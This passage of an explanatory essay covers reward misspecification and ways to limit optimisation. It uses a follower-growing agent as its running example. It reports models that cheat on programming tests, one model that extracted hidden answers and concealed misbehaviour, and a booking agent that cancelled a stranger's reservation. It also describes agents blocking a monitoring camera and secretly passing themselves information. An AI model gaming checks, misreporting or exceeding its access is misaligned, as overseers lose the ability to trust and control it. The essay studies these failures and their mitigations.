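For the expression in square brackets to reach even one terabyte at this threshold, the baseline would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Numbers that small arise when one counts long records, because almost no random terabyte of letters is readable, but the baseline is an average over what a capable agent would do with an unrelated goal, and a small chance of a good result raises it a lot. Suppose one unrelated goal in a million led to a true reward of 1 and the rest to 0. The baseline, including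 half the standard deviation, would then be about 0.0005, and the expression would be less than 5 bits.

The prohibitive totals must therefore come mainly from attainability. An exact outcome, with every comment and its time of posting, surely has much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible. But the owner doesn't care about most of those details, and the theorem can't account for that.

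### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about any other. In reality, if 10,000 fake followers are bad, so are 10,001. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same reward, and rewards are independent across clusters. The formula stays the same, except that *a* is now the chance of reaching a cluster.

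They then argue that this chance may be no greater than for a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. The conclusion depends on this claim. If each outcome in a cluster instead had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the agent could reach at least one outcome in a cluster of 1,000 about one time in 1,000, and the minimum would fall from 0.3 megabytes to 0.3 kilobytes. In a cluster of ten million, it could almost always reach one, and the minimum would fall to 2.3 bits.

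Real clusters are presumably somewhere in between. "Teach fractions honestly to whoever turns up" covers a huge number of outcomes, and the owner can achieve some of them in almost any circumstances. It's less clear that a system would sort outcomes into clusters as she does, particularly outcomes unlike any she has seen.

The theorem also assumes that knowing what is possible tells you nothing about what is good. But people have deliberately made many bad outcomes harder to reach. Platforms delete fake accounts, for example, and courts punish fraud. These safeguards help the owner only as long as her agent can't get round them, and the theorem is about extremely capable agents, which may be able to.

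Finally, the designer must specify the reward once, before the agent learns about its environment. If she could answer questions as they came up, she would need to judge only the outcomes that were possible, and could skip most of the contingency plan. Marklund and colleagues suggest this kind of continual learning as one promising approach.

### The Goldilocks result

The same work contains a more hopeful theorem about agents that optimise less hard. Let P₀ be the agent's starting mix of policies, all of them equally good as far as anyone can tell in advance. The agent chooses a new mix P that maximises

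λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀),

where λ is the optimisation pressure. This multiplies each policy's probability by *e* to the power of λ times its expected proxy reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose about half of the channel's possible policies are good, with a true value of 0.8 and a proxy score of 1. Nearly all the rest are mediocre, with a true value of 0.2 and a proxy score of 0. One in 10,000 is fraudulent, with a true value of −1 and a proxy score of 10.

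| Pressure (λ) | Share of fraudulent policies | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 54% | −0.25 |
| 2 | Nearly 100% | −1.00 |

A little pressure shifts the mix from mediocre policies to good ones, but more pressure shifts it toward fraud. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some level of pressure will improve on the starting mix, as long as some of its policies really are better than others.

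The theorem does not identify the right proxy or the right pressure, and the improvement could be tiny. The owner can't assume that her follower count is one of the proxies that work. In the example, she would also have to stop somewhere between 0.5 and 1 without seeing the last column.

### Does the missing information already exist in text?

People have written a lot about what they want and what they regret, and language models train on terabytes of such text. Any of this information that ended up in the proxy would count under the theorem. A reward model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters can hold at most 140 gigabytes, which is nearly half a million times the amount in the worked case but far less than a million terabytes.

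However, the information has to be in the objective that the system optimises. If a developer trains a model on raw follower counts, the objective contains almost no information about human values, however much the model has read. Yudkowsky has since added a similar distinction to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He says he never claimed that a very intelligent machine would have trouble understanding human values. The essay is about how much has to go into such a machine's goals.

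A prompted agent is a more hopeful case, because the model uses what it learned in training to fill the gaps in "grow the audience", and so may in effect pursue something much closer to what the owner meant. Marklund and colleagues note that a model whose weights no longer change isn't explicitly optimising any objective, but they leave open whether it might behave as if it were.

The main reply to the older arguments is that the Outcome Pump has no concept of a mother, whereas a language model could probably explain why using an agency that resells fake accounts violates the intent of the owner's rule. If the model also acts on that understanding, the owner doesn't need to write down most of her rules.

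### Programming tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested whether models follow the plain meaning of a task when they could score better by violating it. The researchers altered the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. If a function should return 4, for instance, an altered test might require 5. The instructions told the models to follow the description when it conflicted with the tests, and not to modify the tests. A model could pass only by violating the description, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

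The "one-off" version changed a single expected answer. A programmer might suspect that the test was right and the description out of date, although the instructions ruled this out. The "conflicting" version added a contradictory test next to the original, so the same function had to return both 4 and 5 for the same input, which no program can do without cheating.

On tasks drawn from large software projects, GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting versions. It cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off versions of short programming puzzles.

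The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated on the conflicting puzzles. With a prompt to implement the function as described and leave the tests alone, GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, both cheated more than 85% of the time. A stricter prompt to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to shape their code to pass it, reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the larger software projects, however, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time with a strict prompt, compared with 66% with a looser one. An owner whose wording worked on small jobs could easily trust it too much on bigger ones.

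The models also cheated in several ways. Some edited the tests, which every prompt forbade. Others obeyed that rule but wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or that returned a special object which counts as equal to anything. Making the test files read-only prevented the editing, which helped most with models that relied on it, such as Claude Opus 4.1. The other methods remained available, much as the agent could still turn to the agency after the ban on buying accounts.

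Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, honest tasks. A less drastic measure was to let them stop and flag a problem for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. The models seem to have cheated partly because they had no acceptable way to fail. The channel owner could give her agent a similar option by accepting a report that it has run out of decent ways to gain followers.

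GPT-5 could evidently follow the description when a prompt spelled out what to do about a bad test. This suggests that it often understood the task and pursued the score anyway, so these results don't show that the models misunderstood.

### Scores that depend on how one counts cheating

The models in that study date from 2025, but the problem persisted a year later. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up (METR, 2026). It counted exploiting bugs in the test environment and using disallowed methods as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

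METR usually reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it in half of its attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
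| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which could underestimate the model, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and describes the highest as nearly seven working weeks.

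METR also noted that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, which makes it unlikely that the model had misunderstood its instructions. But METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, and hard tests with automatic scoring are an unusually tempting setting. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.) The break-in at Hugging Face in July also happened during a test, and Anadolu quotes OpenAI describing its models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution".

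### The gym waiting list

A smaller incident that year happened in ordinary use. ABC News in Australia reported it, and The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* retells it step by step. A man named Andrew asked his personal AI agent to book him into a popular gym class. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for building such assistants, and used one of Anthropic's Claude models.

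The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and used it to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew, who was also fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. The agent explained that it had been testing whether the system would let one customer cancel another's reservation. Andrew told it to undo the removal, but it couldn't. He then had it draft an email to warn the software's provider.

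According to The Indian Express, Andrew asked whether a move was possible, but Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up. If he only asked a question, the agent did much more than answer it. Either way, a human assistant would have assumed that cancelling a stranger's place was not allowed, much as the worker assumes he shouldn't break the vase.

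Schneier (2026) writes in *AI Genie in the Wild* that he had been using this sort of example as a hypothetical in his security talks. The evidence for the story is thin, however, because it seems to rest on what one user said his agent had told him, and some of Schneier's readers doubted it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, took the story seriously enough to issue a notice, which describes the behaviour as specification gaming. But the notice passes on the ABC report and doesn't mention any investigation by the agency itself.

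A rule against hacking might not have helped Andrew, because the booking system didn't block the cancellation and the agent may not have counted it as hacking. A check in the booking software would have prevented the cancellation however the agent understood the rule. The channel owner can get similar protection by limiting what her agent can do. For example, if it has no payment card, it can't buy followers from a dealer or an agency.

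The Australian Signals Directorate advises people to give agents only low-risk tasks, avoid granting them broad access, and have a person review and approve what they do. For the channel, that could mean replacing the list of forbidden actions with a short list of permitted ones, such as publishing two lessons a week and answering viewers' questions. This would prevent the agent from taking kinds of action she hadn't anticipated, including useful ones. She would still have to check the lessons, because the agent could include an invented tragedy in any of them.

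## Can the system be made to push less hard, or to doubt its measure?

A list of permitted actions limits what the channel owner's agent can do, but the agent still looks for the highest follower count the list allows. Several proposals weaken that search. Another does not change the search but has the agent treat the follower count as uncertain evidence of what the owner wants.

### Stopping at a target

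The simplest way to weaken the search is *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough. If the owner asks for 10,000 followers and no more, the system gains nothing by adding another once it reaches that number. She gives up any growth beyond the target, but she may not mind much.

The target doesn't determine how the agent reaches it, however. An agent that takes the first workable plan it thinks of will probably do something ordinary, but one that takes the plan most likely to work is maximising again, with the probability of success as its new proxy. Suppose better lessons have a 90% chance of reaching the target by the deadline, and 10,000 fake accounts at 2p each have a 99% chance. The second agent buys the fake accounts for £200, and perhaps a few thousand more in case the platform deletes some.

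A satisficing agent could also reach its threshold by handing the job to a maximiser. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, raises this objection, since maximising can be an extremely effective way to reach a threshold. The owner's agent might, for example, hire a promoter and tell him to get as many followers as possible.

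A modest target helps most when the agent already prefers decent methods. A commenter on the forum post *When to use quantilization* imagines teachers who are paid for test scores and can raise them by teaching to the test. If the bonus only requires scores above a threshold, good teachers who care about real learning can expect to earn it without teaching to the test, while bad teachers will still resort to that. The owner should therefore set a target that honest lessons can comfortably reach.

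### Choosing at random from the top

In 2016 Taylor proposed the *quantiliser*. It starts from a base distribution, such as the campaigns people ordinarily run, and ranks those campaigns by the proxy. Then it picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping the base distribution's relative probabilities. With *q* = 1 it imitates ordinary behaviour, and as *q* shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser.

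The quantiliser discards every campaign outside the top fraction *q*, so the probabilities of the rest must grow by a factor of 1/*q* to add up to 1. No campaign becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so the expected harm of any kind is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm under the base distribution. If one ordinary campaign in 10,000 does serious harm and *q* is 1%, the chance of serious harm is at most one in 100. This holds even if every harmful campaign is in the top 1%, and the owner doesn't have to know what the harm is. A maximiser has no such limit, because it always runs the highest-scoring campaign, even if that campaign is harmful.

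The earlier example of the invented tragedies shows the trade-off. In that example, one draft in 100 scores 5 but is worth −3, and the other scores are accurate.

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Share of invented tragedies | Average worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | −0.03 |
| 50% | 2% | 0.73 |
| 20% | 5% | 1.20 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.32 |
| 5% | 20% | 1.12 |
| 2% | 50% | −0.17 |
| 1% | 100% | −3.00 |

The share of tragedies equals the theoretical limit in every row because the tragedies outscore almost everything else. At *q* = 1% the guarantee still holds but is useless. To choose *q* sensibly, the owner needs some idea of how often harm occurs under the base distribution, but rare harms are hard to count.

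The owner could approximate a quantiliser by having a model write 1,000 drafts, keeping the ten with the highest predicted counts and publishing one of them at random. Publishing the best of *n* drafts has a similar guarantee, because it makes no draft more than *n* times as likely to be published as it would be if the model wrote only one. For a given limit on that multiple, though, the quantiliser achieves the highest possible expected score. With normally distributed scores and a limit of 100, it averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best of 100. Sampling is impractical for a plan that takes months to carry out. Training a quantiliser is an open problem, according to one participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

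### When the quantiliser's guarantee applies

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true value into the proxy score and a hidden part that the score misses. If the hidden part is never positive and averages −*k* under the base distribution, then

average true value ≥ average score − *k*/*q*.

In the example, one draft in 100 is worth 8 less than its score, so *k* = 0.08. The top tenth of drafts has an average score of 2.12, and 2.12 − 0.08/0.1 gives the 1.32 in the table.

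The guarantee fails if hidden benefits can be as large as hidden harms. Suppose another draft in 100 is worth 8 *more* than its score because it inspires a few viewers to study mathematics. The hidden part now averages zero, so the base distribution looks safe. But if the inspiring drafts have ordinary scores, the quantiliser mostly discards them and keeps the tragedies. Carey shows that when hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee. When hidden harm is limited but hidden benefit is not, either full optimisation or pure imitation gives the best guarantee.

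Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations and deliberately poor proxies. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and a system trained on that reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers achieved higher true scores than systems trained to maximise the proxies in all three tasks. Only the strictest quantiliser on the hopping task did substantially better than plain imitation, and on the other two tasks, a car stuck in a valley and a pinball game, the quantilisers did somewhat worse. The abstract's claim that quantilisation outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong. Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied.

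### Many choices in a row

The guarantee covers one choice, but a channel makes hundreds. If each campaign independently has a 1-in-100 chance of doing serious harm, the chance that at least one of 100 campaigns does so is 63%. For 100 ordinary campaigns, the chance is 1%.

A quantiliser is less safe when harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose one heated post is harmless, but ten in a row start a feud among the viewers. If one ordinary post in 100 is heated, ten in a row occur by chance once in 10²⁰ runs of ten posts. But if heated posts also score highest, a quantiliser that chooses each post separately with *q* = 1% publishes ten in a row every time.

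The owner can restore the guarantee by quantilising the whole run of ten posts at once, but the gain is smaller. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the average post is then only 0.84 standard deviations better than usual, instead of 2.67. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisers to sequences of decisions and shows that computing the resulting policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. But it assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the harm from the others, which excludes cases like the feud.

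### Paying for distance from the base policy

Developers of language models more commonly use a *KL penalty*. The usual training objective, which Wang and colleagues give, subtracts β from the system's score for each nat of divergence from the base policy. This reweights scripts by their scores, as in the Goldilocks result, and β is the inverse of optimisation pressure.

The penalty limits average drift, but a few bad outputs can still become much more common. For the invented tragedies, the best penalty weight is about 2.5. With that weight, 6% of the drafts are tragedies and the average worth is only 0.18, far below the 1.32 that a quantiliser reaches with *q* = 10%. A tragedy's score of 5 multiplies its probability much more than an honest draft's typical score does, so a penalty heavy enough to keep tragedies rare hardly lets the honest drafts improve. A quantiliser uses only the ranking,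 so the size of the tragedies' lead doesn't affect it. The example therefore favours quantilisers, and capping the scores would narrow the gap. When scores are heavy-tailed, the penalty may provide no protection, because the average score can be enormous even when the KL divergence is tiny.

*Early stopping* means ending the training before the proxy has gone as high as it can. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments with gold reward models, a KL penalty had much the same effect, since it did not improve the gold score that a model reached at a given distance from the base policy. Early stopping takes no extra work to implement and saves computing time, but the developer has to know when to stop. The channel owner could use her quiz to decide. Without it she has to guess, and if her proxy is bad enough, it would be best not to train on it at all.

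### Watching where the system ends up

A KL penalty on a chatbot compares what the new policy and the base policy would do in the same situation, so it can miss gradual drift. If an agent makes each post slightly more heated than the last, no post is unusual given the one before it, yet the channel ends up more heated than the base policy would ever have made it.

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan therefore propose, in *Correlated Proxies*, to limit the shift in the states that a system visits. A good proxy, on their definition, has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the states and actions of the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. They measure the shift by the *chi-squared divergence*, or χ². For each state and action, one divides its frequency under the new policy by its frequency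 under the base policy and subtracts 1, then averages over the new policy's behaviour. If something becomes 1,000 times as common, it counts as 999 in this average but only 6.9 in the KL divergence. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) · χ²) ],

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy.

The formula also applies to choosing among drafts. For a quantiliser, χ² is 1/*q* − 1. If proxy scores are normally distributed and *r* is 0.9, publishing a random draft from the top half guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40 standard deviations, and publishing one from the top tenth guarantees at least 0.50. For the top hundredth, the formula no longer rules out a loss. If *r* is 0.7, the top half guarantees at least 0.12, and the top tenth guarantees no gain. These figures don't assume anything about how the errors relate to quality. The formula also partly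 answers the heavy-tail objection, because a policy with a small χ² can't have a large average proxy score as long as proxy scores have a finite variance.

Laidlaw and his co-authors tested several penalties in simulations. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and without a penalty the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps to keep motorway traffic moving freely. In the insulin simulation, the proxy gave saving money on insulin more weight than the patient's health. The chatbot's "true" reward came from a larger reward model. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

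| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The clearest success is in the insulin task. Giving slightly less insulin at each moment changes the actions only a little, but it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, limiting states is the same as limiting actions, so the last row only compares χ² with KL. Their difference is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty.

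All the penalised results use the penalty strength that worked best. An experimenter can find that strength by looking at the true reward, but the channel owner can't. The theorem suggests a strength, but to calculate it she would need the correlation between followers and learning, which again requires something like the quiz. The method also penalises anything the base policy rarely does, including a much better way to explain fractions.

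### Penalising large effects

*Impact penalties* are based on how the world differs from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. *Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, penalizes the agent for making other states harder to reach. Breaking a vase brings a large penalty because the vase can't be made whole again, whereas moving it brings a small one. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2019, uses a set of auxiliary goals that can be chosen at random. It penalizes any action that changes how well the agent could pursue those goals, for better or worse, so it also discourages the agent from collecting money and access that would help with almost any goal.

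Researchers have tested both methods mainly in small simulated worlds, where the intended task changes little and the damage is easy to separate from it. Growing an audience is different because the task itself is to change what many people do. Suppose an agent gains one point for each follower and loses a fixed amount for each person it affects. If that amount is less than one point, every new follower still raises its score, and if it is more, the agent scores highest by having no audience.

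A penalty based on how much each person changes can even rank outcomes in the opposite order from the owner. It would penalize teaching a viewer fractions, which changes that viewer a great deal, more than buying 10,000 fake accounts, which changes almost nobody. Buying accounts would then look like the gentlest way to grow. The owner could exempt the changes she wants, but she would have to list them, and the difficulty of doing that is why she used a follower count in the first place.

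Impact penalties look more useful for limiting the agent's resources. The owner could penalise the agent for acquiring accounts, passwords or spending power beyond what its next lesson needs, without having to decide which effects on viewers are good.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Some schemes work only over several steps. Suppose the agent uses another name to spread a rumour about the channel, then posts a moving rebuttal that gains many followers. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its own reward plus later rewards, so it reinforces the rumour for the followers the rebuttal gained, even though the rumour itself gained none.

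*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes that credit. Its method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The rumour is then scored only on what the owner thinks of it when she sees it. She doesn't have to uncover the scheme, as long as she doesn't approve of spreading rumours.

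According to a theorem in the same work, a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval score, for example by making a bad step look sensible.

In the main language-model experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and was rewarded if they were valid and correct. It then wrote the program and was rewarded for passing its own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then a poor program that passed them. MONA used the same rewards but did not use the program's reward to train the test-writing step. The MONA-trained model earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. In a second experiment, on loan decisions, ordinary training produced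 a model that secretly passed itself information it was not supposed to use, while training with MONA did not.

In a third experiment, an agent in a small grid world earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera could score twice. The more future steps the training took into account, the more likely the agent was to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval score, a strictly one-step agent solved the task less reliably. A somewhat longer horizon fixed this, and even with large errors they could find a horizon at which the agent did well without blocking the camera.

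The approval score has to be a forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues instead let a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and based approval on the result, the cheating came back. The channel owner has plenty of data on how many followers each kind of post eventually brought, but if she uses it to decide what to approve, she restores the incentive that MONA removed.

The method also reduces performance somewhat, because the system won't learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues mention "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues consider the method unnecessary for current systems and recommend better monitoring first. But they gave that advice in January 2025, a year and a half before OpenAI's agents broke into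 Hugging Face during a test.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as flattery or an invented tragedy that brings in followers on the day it appears. The experiments with language models had only two steps each, and in the programming task the researchers told the model that it was a "bad programmer" so that it had something left to learn. These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism works as described, but little evidence of how it would work for an agent that runs a channel for months.

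### Treating the count as a clue

In all these proposals, the follower count remains the thing to raise. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated reward as an observation about what the designer wants. They assume that she chose it because it would lead to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind. In symbols,

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp( β · V ),

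where V is the expected true value, in those situations, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces. Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the owner was thinking of ordinary lessons with plain titles when she chose follower count as the measure. She might have wanted followers of any kind, followers who are real people, or people who learn something. In the situations she had in mind, all three goals favour the same lessons. Her choice is therefore no evidence of which goal she had, and if the three were equally likely beforehand, they still are.

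Now the agent discovers that £1,000 buys either 50,000 fake accounts or 200 followers through better lessons. The accounts are worth 50,000 under the first goal and nothing under the other two, while the lessons are worth 200 under all three. Doubt alone doesn't stop the agent from buying the accounts, because their average value is about 16,700. An agent that maximises expected value would buy them unless it put the probability of the first goal below 0.4%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine doubt with caution, and their agent picks the plan with the best worst case, which here is the lessons.

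"Inverse Reward Design" tests the idea in a simulated world called Lavaland. The designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass, but doesn't consider lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through lava. The cautious robot goes around it, because the designer's map had no lava and any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. It also mostly avoided lava when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw sensor readings. It did less well when the designer had based the reward on a terrain classifier that could mistake lava for a target.

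Caution also makes the robot avoid unforeseen good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold; for the channel, an example might be a new way of teaching. The method also requires the agent's list of possible goals to include the true goal or something close to it. If no goal on the list includes honesty, the invented tragedy may score best under all of them, in which case the agent will have no doubt about it. The 2017 experiments used simple rewards in small worlds, and the calculation requires solving a planning problem for many possible rewards.

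*From Curiosity to Caution*, the 2026 paper on best-of-*n* selection, applies a related form of caution to language models. Its method lowers a draft's proxy score if the draft looks unfamiliar to a model trained on typical answers. The paper reports that this reduces reward hacking. Unlike inverse reward design, the method doesn't try to infer what the designer meant.

### Asking the owner or updating the measure

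An agent that knows where its possible goals conflict can ask its designer which one is intended. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be the key to handling misspecified goals. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes a method that asks the designer to compare possible rewards in a series of questions, choosing those that should reveal most about the true reward. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that such systems could benefit from better ways of explaining their uncertainty to people. A system growing the channel's audience would do better to ask "Do followers count if they aren't real people?" than to ask for approval of an agency's invoice.

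Alternatively, the owner can update the measure while the system is running. In online preference learning, she regularly compares some of the system's recent posts, and a reward model learns from her choices. This updates the measure to cover new kinds of post, including ones that neither she nor the system would have asked about. But the system acts on the old measure until the next update.

The two methods use her attention differently. Suppose the agent publishes 100 posts a week, one in 100 contains an invented story, and she has time to judge 20 posts chosen at random. She has an 18% chance of seeing an invented story in the first week and a 55% chance within four weeks, by which time the agent will have published about four. An agent that asks before publishing could raise the first one with her in a single question before it goes out, but only if it recognises that the story is doubtful.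 Random sampling doesn't depend on the agent recognising this.

Asking also delays the work. If the owner answers questions once a day, the agent will miss any topic that is popular for only a few hours. If the agent asks too often, she may start approving everything without reading it. The owner could let the agent publish ordinary lessons freely and require an answer only before it spends money, opens an account or makes a claim about a real person. In those cases, a day's delay usually does little harm and a mistake is hard to undo.

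Some evidence suggests that language models use such an option. GPT-5 cheated far less on the contradictory programming tests when it could flag a problem, but the option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1, so the owner can't assume that her agent will ask just because it is allowed to.

It also matters whose answers the system learns from. Viewers react to every post for free, but a measure updated from their reactions is another form of engagement. If the owner gives the answers herself, the system learns from one person's approval and may start writing posts that appeal to her. To guard against this, she could sometimes judge a post only after seeing how the viewers did on the quiz, and use the result to check the reward model without training on it.
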